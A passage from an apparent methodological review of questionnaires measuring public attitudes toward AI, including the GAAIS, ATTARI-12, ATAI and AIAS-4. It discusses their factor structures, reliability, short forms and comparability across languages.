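Suppose a person is at 1 on the line. For an easy item at −1, their log-odds of agreeing are 2, a probability of 88%. For a hard item at 2, they are −1, a probability of 27%. In the GAAIS, the statement that AI has many beneficial applications is easy, since nearly everyone agrees with it, and the one about wanting to use AI in one's own job is much harder. With five answer options, the model has four steps, the first being from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", and each step has its own difficulty. Schepman and Rodway used this version, called the polytomous form.

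Rasch analysis helps in shortening a scale because it shows which levels of attitude each item measures best. Factor analysis might favour five items that correlate strongly but are all about equally easy to agree with. Those items would separate critics from everyone else, but not mild supporters from keen ones. Rasch analysis would show that the set lacked items that are harder to agree with. It can also show whether the answer options work in the intended order, so that people who choose "neutral" have attitudes between those of people who disagree and people who agree.

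The model is stricter than ordinary factor analysis because it requires every item in a subscale to be equally sensitive to the attitude, whereas factor analysis lets each item have its own loading. If the items meet this requirement, the sum of a person's answers contains all the information they hold about that person's attitude, so there is no need to weight the items. The full GAAIS falls short of this requirement, with loadings in the negative subscale ranging from 0.31 to 0.85.

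Items that do well in the samples used to select them may do worse elsewhere, so in 2024 Schepman and Rodway gave the short scale to a new sample of 500 people, representative of the UK population, which brought the total to 1,406. They report good results from both the factor analysis and the Rasch analysis, again with two dimensions. The new sample improves on the earlier ones, which had an average age in the mid-thirties and were not presented as nationally representative. It also dates from after the spread of chatbots, so the division into favourable and unfavourable views has persisted even though what people have in mind when they read "Artificial Intelligence" has changed a lot.

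Schepman and Rodway describe the short scale's correlations with the Technology Readiness Index as predictive validity. Since the Index is itself an attitude questionnaire, convergent validity would be the more usual term. They also found that both subscales were related to how comfortable people felt with seven types of AI application. This is closer to real prediction, although it still relies on stated comfort rather than behaviour.

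## The ATTARI-12: one score, and the dispute over one dimension or two

Schepman and Rodway advise researchers not to combine the two GAAIS scores. Stein and colleagues, a group of German psychologists, instead designed the ATTARI-12 to give a single score, because they view liking and disliking AI as opposite ends of one dimension. They used equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items, and answers to the favourable items grouped separately from answers to the unfavourable ones, much as they do in the GAAIS. Teams in Korea, Poland, Japan and China have since found a similar split in translated versions. Researchers still disagree about whether the split reflects a second dimension of attitude or only the way the items are worded.

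### Why Stein and colleagues wanted one score

Stein and colleagues examined five existing questionnaires and found faults in all of them. Three covered only fears and concerns. Three divided attitude into several scores, which the team thought made the results harder to interpret. Some were long, while the ATAI was less reliable because it had only five items. None took account of the traditional division of attitudes into beliefs, feelings and behaviour.

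They object that the GAAIS subscales, which they call "acceptance" and "fear", are opposite poles of one spectrum, but those are the names of the ATAI's two scores. The GAAIS subscales mostly concern usefulness and unease, which are less obviously opposites, since a person can find a tool useful and still feel uneasy about it.

Stein and colleagues also wanted to measure attitudes toward AI as a set of abilities, separate from any product or physical form. Earlier research had suggested that people judge a digital mind differently once they can see what it looks like. Respondents therefore first read a short definition, which describes AI as able to do tasks that typically require human intelligence and mentions that it may be part of a computer, an online platform or a robot.

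### How the twelve items balance content and wording

The team wrote 24 items and dropped those that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to others. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page lists the remaining 12, two favourable and two unfavourable for each component of attitude.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | "AI will make this world a better place"; "AI offers solutions to many world problems" | "AI has more disadvantages than advantages"; "AI creates problems rather than solving them" |
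| Feelings | "I look forward to future AI developments"; "When I think about AI, I have mostly positive feelings" | "I have strong negative emotions about AI"; "I am afraid of AI" |
| Behaviour | "I want to use technologies that rely on AI"; "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it" | "I prefer technologies that do not feature AI"; "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" |

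This balance avoids an ambiguity in the GAAIS, whose two subscales differ in subject as well as in direction. If favourable and unfavourable ATTARI-12 items form separate groups, this cannot be because one group contains beliefs and the other feelings.

Several ATTARI-12 items require respondents to weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Someone who sees great benefits and great dangers in AI can't clearly report both when rating the statement that AI has more disadvantages than advantages, and will probably choose the midpoint. GAAIS items such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" don't require this weighing. Mixed views are therefore less likely to show up in ATTARI-12 responses, however researchers score them.

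### Four models of the same answers

For their first study, Stein and colleagues recruited 601 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 111, mostly for failing to describe the study's topic, which left 490. They then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare four models, each with a general factor underlying all 12 items.

| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
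|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor only | 434.77 | 54 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| General + beliefs and feelings | 327.39 | 46 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| General + unfavourable wording | 109.64 | 48 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| General + wording + beliefs and feelings | 93.91 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The RMSEA of 0.03 that the article's text gives for the third model is probably a slip. The chi-square implies an RMSEA of about 0.05, and 0.03 is the value of a different fit index in the same row of the table.

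Once the model includes wording, adding beliefs and feelings improves the fit only slightly (p = 0.041). The simpler model has the lower Bayesian information criterion (14,212 against 14,236), a measure that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower.

In the third model, a favourable item depends only on the general factor G. An unfavourable item, after reverse-scoring, also depends on a wording factor W that is uncorrelated with G:

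favourable answer = intercept + a × G + error

unfavourable answer = intercept + a × G + b × W + error

Each item has its own loadings a and b. Based on the sums of the squared loadings, G accounts for 79% of the variation that the items share and W accounts for 21%.

A more practical measure is hierarchical omega, the share of variation in a score that comes from one factor alone. For the 12-item score, omega for the general factor was 0.83, or 83% of the variation. The published loadings imply that W contributes another 11% and random error about 6%. Alpha was 0.93, close to the sum of the first two shares, because it includes all variation that the items share, even when it comes from a shared reaction to phrasing.

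The wording factor accounts for 38% of the variation in a score made from the six unfavourable items (an omega of 0.38), and the general factor accounts for about 53%. A separate unfavourable score would therefore largely, but not entirely, repeat the general one. Stein and colleagues concluded that the scale is "essentially unidimensional", meaning that one dimension dominates enough to justify one score.

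However, the 83% depends on which items the model gives an extra factor. The favourable items have none, so everything they share counts as general attitude, and their loadings on the general factor average 0.78, against 0.59 for the unfavourable items. Researchers could equally give the extra factor to the favourable items instead, and the general factor would then mainly reflect what the unfavourable items share.

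The third model is also closer to the two-factor model of the GAAIS than it looks. Suppose that favourable items reflect a factor F, that reverse-scored unfavourable items reflect a factor U, and that the two correlate at r. U then consists of a part that F predicts and a remainder R that is unrelated to F:

U = r × F + √(1 − r²) × R

With F in place of G and R in place of W, this is Stein and colleagues' model, except that the ratio of b to a must be the same for every unfavourable item. The ratio is nearly constant in the American data. Each unfavourable item implies a value of r, equal to a / √(a² + b²), and the six values range from 0.70 to 0.82, with an average of 0.76. Two factors correlated at about 0.76 should therefore describe the answers almost as well as one general factor and a wording factor. Stein and colleagues did not include a two-factor model in their comparison.

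### What the single score correlates with

A single score could still be useful if it relates to other attitudes as a general attitude should. In the American sample, the score correlated with two specific attitudes, toward voice assistants (0.60) and toward robots (0.68), which correlated with each other at 0.44. If the general attitude were the only thing linking them, the expected correlation would be 0.60 × 0.68, or about 0.41. Opinions about the two products thus seem to overlap mainly because both draw on a general view of AI. But respondents had just read a definition of AI that mentions robots, which probably raised the score's correlation with attitudes toward robots.

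ATTARI-12 scores were almost unrelated to a tendency to give socially desirable answers. This finding comes only from the American sample, because the German version of the desirability measure was too unreliable to use.

In the German retest, scores a month apart correlated at 0.80, and the average hardly changed (3.51 and 3.49). At the first sitting, the students also answered four questions about whether they wanted a career involving AI. Their interest in such a career correlated at 0.64 with their attitude on the same day and at 0.56 with their attitude a month later, so a passing mood cannot explain much of the link. Overlapping content may explain more, because one career item, "I would prefer a position in which AI plays no role", is very close to the ATTARI-12 item about preferring technologies without AI.

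The third study examined personality in another 298 Americans. Stein and colleagues registered 11 predictions in advance, and the results supported three. Attitudes were more favourable among agreeable people (standardised coefficient 0.27) and less favourable among older people (−0.17) and people with a stronger general tendency to suspect secret plots behind public events, known as conspiracy mentality (−0.22). Gender, the other four Big Five traits and three "dark" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and the tendency to manipulate others known as Machiavellianism) were not significantly related to attitudes. Together, the predictors explained 14% of the variation in attitudes.

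The result for conspiracy mentality fits the British finding that people who distrust corporations hold less favourable views of AI. However, introverts had clearly more favourable GAAIS scores, while extraversion was unrelated to ATTARI-12 scores. The studies used different questionnaires in different countries, and either difference could explain this mismatch.

Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people think more about a new technology's opportunities than about its risks. In the British data, agreeableness had no relation to the positive GAAIS score (−0.01) and a small one to the negative score (0.13), which suggests that agreeable people were less concerned about AI rather than more enthusiastic. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but the ATTARI-12's single score could not have detected it.

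### Mixed feelings and the habit of agreeing

Let P be a person's average agreement with the six favourable items and N the average agreement with the six unfavourable ones, both before reverse-scoring. Then

ATTARI-12 score = 3 + (P − N) / 2

The score keeps the difference between P and N and discards their sum. Three very different respondents can therefore get the same result.

| Answers to all 12 items | P | N | Single score | Two scores (favourable; unfavourable, reverse-scored) |
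|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5; 1 |
| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3; 3 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1; 5 |

People who favour two scores think the person in the first row is ambivalent, both enthusiastic about AI and troubled by it, and that the third person is neither. People who favour one score suspect that the first person agrees with any statement shown. If so, the 5 and the 1 are both misleading, and the 3 is at least harmless. Ambivalence and a habit of agreeing both raise P and N together, so researchers cannot use model fit to distinguish them.

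Krägeloh and colleagues draw on an account by John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson in which favourable and unfavourable evaluations are partly separate processes. Sometimes one rises as the other falls, but both can be active at once. People seem likely to feel this ambivalence about AI, because its benefits and dangers often concern different things. A patient may welcome AI that reads scans but fear AI that spreads false news.

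The best direct evidence that people can be both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it comes from a study that argues for a single total score. Fujikawa, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 326 medical students and junior doctors. 292 agreed that they looked forward to future AI developments and 170 agreed that they were afraid of AI, so at least 136 (42%) must have agreed with both statements. A habit of agreeing cannot account for most of them, because only 27 people in the sample agreed that they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentage may not hold for Japanese medical trainees in general.

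However, this ambivalence has little to do with the two factors that Fujikawa and colleagues found. Of the six unfavourable items, the one about being afraid had the lowest loading on their negative factor (0.30), while the items about AI causing problems and having disadvantages loaded above 0.7. A trainee who is excited, afraid and quite willing to use AI would get a fairly favourable score on both halves of the scale, so a researcher would have to look at the fear item itself to find such people.

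The American loadings suggest that phrasing explains much of the extra factor. If mixed feelings were its main source, the unfavourable behaviour items should have low loadings on it, because nobody can consistently agree both that they would rather choose a technology with AI and that they prefer technologies without it. But their loadings are 0.46 and 0.48, about the same as the 0.45 for being afraid of AI, and a person can be both afraid of AI and enthusiastic about it. The highest loading, 0.61, belongs to the statement that AI creates problems rather than solving them, which is hard to agree with while feeling ambivalent. Real attitudes may still contribute something, since an indifferent person could reject both behaviour statements, and the two unfavourable behaviour items depend more on the general factor than the other four unfavourable items do.

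### Evidence from the translated versions

The Korean adaptation tested the two explanations against each other. In *Validation of the Korean Version of the Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Lee, Kim and Ahn (2025) first ran an exploratory analysis on 223 adults and found two factors, one for each kind of wording. In a second sample of 223, they compared a two-factor model with the model of Stein and colleagues, and Stein's model fitted better. This is weaker support for a single attitude than it appears, because the two-factor model is a restricted version of Stein's model, so its chi-square can never be lower, whether attitudes have one dimension or two.

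In a Polish sample of 332 people, Juranek and Pochwatko found that a model with a general factor and a wording factor did not fit well enough (CFI 0.92, RMSEA 0.125). The fit became good (CFI 0.99, RMSEA 0.04) only when they added separate factors for beliefs, feelings and behaviour, but a model with that many factors can also fit a lot of chance variation. Inattention might produce a wording factor. People who overlook that a statement is unfavourable answer it in the wrong direction, which makes the unfavourable items agree with one another more than with the rest. On the platform that supplied most of the respondents, 42% failed an attention check. Juranek and Pochwatko removed everyone who failed, but a single check will not catch every careless reader.

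The split between favourable and unfavourable items also remains after stricter screening for careless responses. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, surveyed Chinese undergraduates and dropped anyone who finished in under 90 seconds or gave the same answer to every item. Among the remaining 920, the favourable and unfavourable factors correlated at 0.47 in one half of the sample and 0.61 in the other. Hierarchical omega was only 0.54, so the case for a single score is much weaker for these students than for the Americans, even though the calculation methods differed somewhat.

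Li and colleagues conclude that students organise their views of AI by emotional tone, positive or negative, instead of by beliefs, feelings and behaviour. Their data give good evidence against the division into beliefs, feelings and behaviour. When they fitted a factor for each, the estimated correlations between the factors were above 0.98, and the model broke down. The claim about emotional tone goes beyond the data, because they did not test a model with a wording factor, and a reaction to positive or negative phrasing would produce the same two groups of items.

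These results don't fit well with the official scoring instructions, which allow researchers to calculate subscores for beliefs, feelings and behaviour alongside the total. Those components played much of a role only in the Polish data. The instructions don't mention subscores for favourable and unfavourable items, even though that division appears repeatedly in the results.

Fujikawa and colleagues also found that two factors fitted the data better than one (CFI 0.91 against 0.80). They attributed this to the wording of the items and suggested that researchers keep using the total score for international comparisons. They left open whether two scores might be more useful.

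### Evidence that could settle the question

If favourable and unfavourable answers reflect different attitudes, they should have different causes and consequences. The strongest evidence of such differences comes from the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory, a questionnaire with two eight-item subscales that Krägeloh and colleagues developed with 604 American adults. Its positive and negative scores correlated at only −0.29. On a range from 8 to 40, positive scores averaged 20.5 among people with no more than a high school education and 26.1 among those with postgraduate degrees, while negative scores did not differ by education. A habit of agreeing could explain this only if better-educated people were more inclined to agree with statements of any kind.

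A second finding from the same study is less convincing. People with more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress scored higher on both subscales, and Krägeloh and colleagues suggest that distress makes people more alert to both benefits and risks. But respondents who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both the subscales and the distress questions, so this tendency alone could explain the pattern.

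The Inventory's positive and negative items also cover different topics. The positive ones concern topics such as health care, inequality and the environment, and the negative ones concern topics such as privacy, cyberattacks and misinformation. A person could agree with all 16 items without contradicting themselves or feeling ambivalent about any particular use of AI. The low correlation therefore shows that hopes about some topics are only weakly related to fears about others, not that liking and disliking the same thing are separate. Krägeloh and colleagues accept that the relation may depend on the items, and mention an Indian study of attitudes toward robots in which positive and negative scores had a weak positive correlation.

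A better test would vary topic and direction independently. For example, respondents could rate how far they agree that AI is dangerous, safe, useful and useless. If people have separate attitudes toward danger and usefulness, answers about "safe" should correlate mainly with answers about "dangerous". If phrasing causes the split, they should correlate mainly with answers about "useful", because both statements are favourable. The ATTARI-12 partly does this by balancing favourable and unfavourable wording within beliefs, feelings and behaviour, but it does not pair statements on the same topic throughout. The GAAIS and the Inventory do so even less.

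Stein and colleagues have made their data public, so researchers could also check whether conspiracy mentality or age relates differently to the two halves of the scale. They could use the German data to test whether the gap between a student's two half-scores was stable over a month. Momentary carelessness would not produce a stable gap, although a habit of agreeing might.

A newer questionnaire from largely the same team avoids the split by leaving out unfavourable statements. *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence in work, healthcare, and education* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents nine items, all favourable to AI, with one each on beliefs, feelings and behaviour for each of the three settings. The scale is short enough for large social surveys, but a respondent who strongly agrees with every item scores 5, rather than 3 as on the ATTARI-12.

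## Very short scales and what they lose

Many studies have room for only a few attitude questions, so researchers often choose scales even shorter than the nine-item one by Gnambs, Stein and colleagues. Two common choices are the five-item Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) and the four-item AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4). The ATAI covers both hopes and fears, but its scores contained a lot of random error in the original samples. The AIAS-4 has much less random error but covers only the good side of AI.

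### The ATAI: two items on acceptance, three on fear

Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published the ATAI in 2021, in German, Chinese and English. They based it on a German media debate about whether AI would destroy jobs or harm humanity, and wrote the five items directly instead of selecting them from a larger pool. People answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Two items form the acceptance score: "I trust artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind". The other three form the fear score and ask about being afraid of AI, AI destroying humankind, and AI causing many job losses. The fear score runs in the opposite direction to the negative GAAIS subscale, on which a high score means less concern.

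| | Germany | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 461 | 413 | 84 |
| CFI of the two-factor model | 0.976 | 0.870 | 0.933 |
| RMSEA | 0.075 | 0.202 | 0.127 |
| Loading of the job-loss item | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Alpha, acceptance | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Alpha, fear | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The model fitted fairly well in Germany and badly in China, and the UK sample was too small to support firm conclusions. The developers attributed the poor fit in China to the job-loss item. More than four fifths of respondents in each country were students, and the developers suggested that the item might fit better among workers whose jobs were at risk. Schepman and Rodway's 2019 data give little support for this, because their respondents all had jobs and a similar item still failed to load on the negative factor. Schepman and Rodway dropped their item, while the ATAI's developers kept theirs,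 which preserved a common worry but made the scale somewhat less reliable.

### Why the ATAI's reliability differs between studies

Recent studies have found the ATAI more reliable than its developers did. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) gave it to two American samples in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. Reliability was 0.83 for acceptance and 0.82 for fear among 376 people, and 0.85 and 0.77 among another 290. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a 2025 study of about 1,050 people, found a reliability of 0.77 for both scores, using five answer options instead of 11.

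*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on 205 adults, gives alphas of 0.65 and 0.66 for the ATAI. It most likely quotes these figures from earlier research, because they match those from the German sample of 2021 and the paper's next sentence describes another result of that study. The protocol for a chatbot trial, *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, gives the same two numbers and credits them to the original research. The 2026 paper is therefore not evidence that the ATAI still performs this poorly.

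Reliability depends on the respondents as well as the items. If random error stays the same, a group with more varied attitudes gives higher reliability, because true differences make up more of the variation in scores. The 2021 samples were mostly students in their early twenties, while the Americans in the first sample of Lau and colleagues were aged 19 to 79. But the variance in true attitudes would have to triple for this alone to raise reliability from 0.65 to 0.85. People may also have firmer opinions now that they use AI themselves. In the second American sample, which excluded anyone who never used AI, 92% used it at least a few times a week.

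The job-loss item must also have behaved differently in the first American sample. An alpha of 0.82 for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.60 between them, which is impossible if one item is nearly unrelated to the other two. The developers may have been right that the item would work better outside universities, although AI also became a more plausible threat to jobs between 2019 and 2026. Researchers who use the ATAI should calculate its reliability in their own sample instead of relying on an old figure.

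### How the AIAS went from five items to four

Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, criticised the ATAI for asking about extremes such as the destruction of humankind and for having more items on fear than on acceptance. The first version of the new scale had five items, which people rated from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely agree):

1. AI will improve my life.
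2. AI will improve my work.
3. I will use AI technology in the future.
4. AI technology is a threat to humans (reverse-scored).
5. AI technology is positive for humanity.

Grassini gave these items to 230 British adults, who had first read an overview of AI with examples such as virtual assistants and grammar checkers. The four favourable items correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat item correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34. An exploratory factor analysis grouped the first three items into one factor, with an alpha of 0.89, and the last two into another, with an alpha of 0.50. Grassini then removed the threat item, which raised alpha for the whole scale from 0.83 to 0.90 and left a single factor.

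All four remaining items in the AIAS-4 are favourable to AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), which uses the scale as a control variable, lists them and notes that none needs reverse-scoring. The scale therefore cannot separate enthusiasm for AI from a habit of agreeing with statements, and neither can the nine-item scale by Gnambs, Stein and colleagues.

Grassini suggests that people misunderstood the threat item or that it measured fear instead of a general attitude. If it measured fear, the AIAS-4 has one dimension only because Grassini removed the item that reflected a second. With only one unfavourable item, Grassini could not tell whether fear or wording explained the answers to it, and the same question remains open for the ATTARI-12. The removed item was also the one on which answers varied most.

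The four-item version fitted very well among 300 American adults (CFI 0.999, RMSEA 0.029), but this was an easy test. Four items have six correlations between them, and the model estimates four loadings to explain them, leaving only two degrees of freedom. The single-factor ATTARI-12 model had 54. The result shows that the four favourable items share a single factor, which their high correlations had already made likely.

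The item on future use is a prediction about oneself, and someone who dislikes AI may agree with it because an employer will require them to use AI. Agreement was higher than for the other three items, averaging 7.1 among the Americans, compared with 5.5 for the item on work. Like the two GAAIS items about wanting to use AI, the item also inflates correlations with AI use.

### How length affects reliability

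Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for how reliability changes with the length of a test. If the new version is n times as long as the old one, then

new reliability = (n × old reliability) / [1 + (n − 1) × old reliability]

Doubling the length of a scale with a reliability of 0.65 raises its reliability to 1.30 / 1.65, or about 0.79. Doubling it again gives 0.88. The gains shrink because less error remains for each added item to cancel out. The two-item acceptance score would need about 14 items to reach 0.93, the alpha of the ATTARI-12 in its first American sample.

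The formula assumes that the added items are as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. When they are less closely related, adding them can lower alpha, as the threat item did in the AIAS.

The formula also predicts that cutting the ATTARI-12 to four typical items would lower its alpha from 0.93 to about 0.82. The AIAS-4 reaches 0.90 with four items because its items are more alike, with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with about 0.53 for the ATTARI-12.

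### How random error weakens correlations

Random error in a scale makes its correlations with other variables smaller than the correlations between the things being measured. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between attitude and an outcome is 0.50, and the reliability of the outcome measure is 0.92. An attitude scale with a reliability of 0.93 should show a correlation of about 0.46, and one with a reliability of 0.65 should show about 0.39. The first correlation accounts for 21% of the variation in the outcome and the second for 15%. A reader comparing two such studies might think attitude mattered more in one, although they differed only in how reliably they measured it.

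The formula can also rule out random error as the explanation for a difference between correlations. In the 2021 German sample, the ATAI's developers asked people how willing they were to use self-driving cars, Siri, Alexa and two humanoid robots. Willingness was more closely related to acceptance (correlations of 0.31 to 0.47) than to fear (−0.12 to −0.25). The two scores were almost equally reliable, so the gap remains after correcting for error in the scale. For self-driving cars, the correction changes the correlations from 0.47 and −0.25 to roughly 0.58 and −0.31.

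### Why moderation tests suffer more

Random error has a more serious effect when researchers test whether attitude changes the AI label penalty. Researchers assign the label themselves, so it has no measurement error, but error in the attitude scores shrinks the expected moderation coefficient, b3, to its true value multiplied by the scores' reliability. In the earlier example, where b3 was 0.3, a reliability of 0.65 would reduce the expected estimate to about 0.2. The estimated penalty would then be about 0.8 instead of 0.9 for people one point below the average attitude, and about 0.4 instead of 0.3 for people one point above it.

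The overall slope of attitude shrinks in the same proportion, but studies usually have more than enough people to detect it. The table starts from a case in which 100 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the overall slope with a perfect scale. It shows roughly how many people a study needs for the same chance in other cases, if each person sees one label.

| Effect to detect | Perfect scale | Reliability 0.93 | Reliability 0.65 |
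|---|---|---|---|
| Overall slope of attitude | 100 | 108 | 154 |
| Moderation, with b3 as large as the overall slope | 400 | 430 | 615 |
| Moderation, with b3 half as large | 1,600 | 1,720 | 2,462 |

A study with 400 people would almost certainly detect the overall slope even with the worst scale in the table. But its chance of detecting a b3 of the same size would fall from 80% with a perfect scale to about 62% with the worst one.

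In *No-way Interactions*, a 2014 post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn also concluded that studies testing whether a known effect disappears under another condition need at least four times as many people. In *Power Analysis for Moderated Multiple Regression*, Brown and Abulela advise researchers to also allow for measurement error when planning sample size.

All four AIAS-4 items are favourable to AI, so people who tend to agree with any statement get higher scores than their attitudes justify. This tendency counts as reliable variation in alpha, so a high alpha does not rule it out. It can inflate the overall slope, but it acts like random error in the estimate of b3 and makes that coefficient too small. The AIAS-4 could therefore exaggerate how well attitude predicts ratings and make attitude's effect on the AI label penalty harder to detect.

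### The case for short scales

Short scales cost less and fit more easily into surveys on other subjects. Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues (2021), in *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, estimate that their three-item questionnaire takes about 30 seconds. At that pace, the 20-item GAAIS would take more than three minutes, which is expensive in a survey of thousands of people. Bored or tired respondents also answer less carefully, so a long questionnaire can lose some of the precision its extra items should add.

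Some long scales also contain items that add little, as Juranek and Pochwatko suspected of the Polish ATTARI-12. Schepman and Rodway kept both GAAIS subscales when they halved the scale's length. *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* (Novotny, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that a six-item scale with one score fitted very well in surveys of 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. Its scores also predicted acceptance of several AI applications. Six or ten items may often be a reasonable compromise, because the first few items added increase reliability the most.

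The items a short scale leaves out matter more. Krägeloh and colleagues consider both the ATAI and the AIAS-4 useful for quick assessments but too narrow to cover more detailed themes. Alpha cannot detect this narrowness, because it depends only on the items that are present. A scale made of four rewordings of "AI will improve my life" would have an excellent alpha but would not measure fear of AI or views about privacy and jobs. Choosing items to maximise alpha can make coverage worse, because the items that differ most from the rest are removed first.

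The GAAIS results give a rough idea of how much a short scale loses by including only favourable items. The underlying favourable and unfavourable factors correlated at 0.49 in the first 2021 sample. If a balanced attitude gives equal weight to both, even a perfect measure of the favourable half would correlate with it at only √[(1 + 0.49) / 2], or 0.86. A balanced scale with a reliability of about 0.75 would correlate with it just as strongly. People who think that liking and disliking AI are opposite ends of one dimension would estimate a much smaller loss, because they think the favourable items already measure the whole attitude.

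### Single-item measures

Some researchers measure attitude with a single question, as does one of the fiction studies discussed later. Methodologists have traditionally discouraged this, partly because alpha cannot be calculated for a single item. Their advice has critics, and Spector takes up their case in *Single-Item Measures Are Better Than You Think*, despite having written a handbook on building multi-item scales.

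The best evidence for single items comes from advertising. *Single Versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes* (2018) used results from 189 studies and found effects of the same size whether researchers used one item or several. But this applied only when the object and the quality being rated were both concrete, with one clear meaning. An advertisement that someone has just watched is concrete in this sense, but "artificial intelligence" is not, because one respondent may think of a chatbot and another of a weapon. The finding therefore supports using a single question to measure how much people liked a particular story or picture more than it supports using one to measure attitudes toward AI in general.

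Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, compared single items with longer scales in two German-speaking samples, of 151 and 386 people. One item asked people how far they agreed that their attitude toward AI was positive, and the other asked the same about a negative attitude. Among the 157 people in the second sample who knew ChatGPT, the positive item correlated at 0.77 with the positive GAAIS subscale and at 0.79 with ATAI acceptance. The negative item correlated at 0.67 with the negative GAAIS subscale and at 0.63 with ATAI fear.

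By the attenuation formula, a correlation of 0.79 with ATAI acceptance scores implies that the positive item has a reliability of at least 0.62, even if the ATAI scores contained no random error. The two-item acceptance score had a similar reliability of 0.65 in 2021. The estimate for the positive item may be somewhat high, because people answered all the questions in one sitting and a habit of agreeing would raise the correlations between favourable items.

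The two single items also bear on the dispute over whether attitudes toward AI have one dimension or two. They correlated at −0.77, compared with −0.48 for the two GAAIS subscales and −0.57 for the two ATAI scores in the same people. Single items usually contain more random error, which should have made their correlation weaker. It was probably stronger because the two items ask about the same thing in opposite directions, while the subscales ask about different hopes and fears. Much of the apparent independence of favourable and unfavourable views may therefore come from differences in the items' topics. However, people may also have noticed that the two statements were opposites and tried to answer consistently.

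Montag and Ali found that ATAI acceptance was the best predictor of trust in ChatGPT in their first sample, ahead of the much longer GAAIS. This is weaker support for short scales than it appears, because half of the acceptance score is the item "I trust artificial intelligence". The ATAI's developers had asked people how much they trusted Siri, Alexa and the other products, but did not report how those answers correlated with the ATAI, because the shared word "trust" could have inflated the correlation.

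## Whether scores can be compared across scales, languages and years

Studies of attitudes toward AI use different questionnaires and languages, and some collected their data before ChatGPT was released. To combine their results, a reader needs to know whether an average of 3.6 in one study means the same as 3.6 in another. Researchers have seldom checked this, and the few checks have given mixed results.

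### Different scales under one name

Olpak mapped 51 studies of attitudes toward AI, part of a larger set of 298 on psychological scales about AI, in which attitude was the most common subject. Twenty-seven of the 51 introduced a new scale, and the other 24 adapted or tested an existing one, most often the GAAIS (seven studies) or the AIAS-4 (six). The scales had between 4 and 44 items. Sixteen studies drew respondents from Türkiye and five from China, and only four covered more than one country.

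Two scales with the same number of dimensions can measure different things. The GAAIS has a favourable and an unfavourable dimension, but another two-dimensional scale in the review separates AI's "operational and workforce impact" from its "clinical benefits". A six-dimensional scale for the workplace includes job insecurity and how humanlike AI seems. Olpak asks whether such factors are part of an attitude or only related to it. This matters for prediction because a worker's fear of dismissal might affect their use of an AI tool whatever they think of AI.

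For the review, Olpak searched one database for English-language articles with "scale" or "instrument" in the title. That search would miss the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory and the Chinese ATTARI-12 study, whose titles contain neither word. Olpak also did not grade the quality of the studies, so the review cannot show which scale has the best evidence.

The same score can mean different things on two scales, even when they have the same number of answer options. A 3 is neutral on the GAAIS but means moderate agreement on the Inventory, where the options run from "not agree at all" to "completely agree". Someone with no opinion might choose 3 on the GAAIS and 1 on the Inventory.

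The best way to compare two scales is to give both to the same people. In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) gave the AIAS-4 and the GAAIS to 510 Polish adults. AIAS-4 scores correlated at 0.83 with the positive GAAIS subscale and at 0.48 with the negative one. Correcting for random error raises these figures to about 0.91 and 0.55. A finding about the AIAS-4 should therefore usually hold for the positive GAAIS subscale too, but it is much weaker evidence about people's concerns, which the negative subscale measures.

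The ATAI measures both acceptance and fear of AI. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) found that its fear score correlated at 0.80 with the negative GAAIS subscale and its acceptance score at 0.66 with the positive one, after reverse-scoring the unfavourable items on both scales.

Even a perfect correlation between two scales would only mean that they rank people in the same order. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly, but 30 degrees is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit.

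### The steps of an invariance test

Translating a scale creates a similar problem, because people with the same attitude may answer the translated items differently. Measurement invariance means that the items work the same way in each group. To test for it, researchers extend the factor model so that each group g can have its own values:

answer to item i in group g = intercept(i, g) + loading(i, g) × T + error

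The intercept is the baseline for an item, the answer expected from someone whose attitude T is zero. Researchers fit a series of models, each stricter than the last:

| Step | What must be the same in every group | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which factor | saying that the scale has the same structure |
| Metric | the loadings as well | comparing how strongly attitude relates to other things |
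| Scalar | the intercepts as well | comparing group averages |
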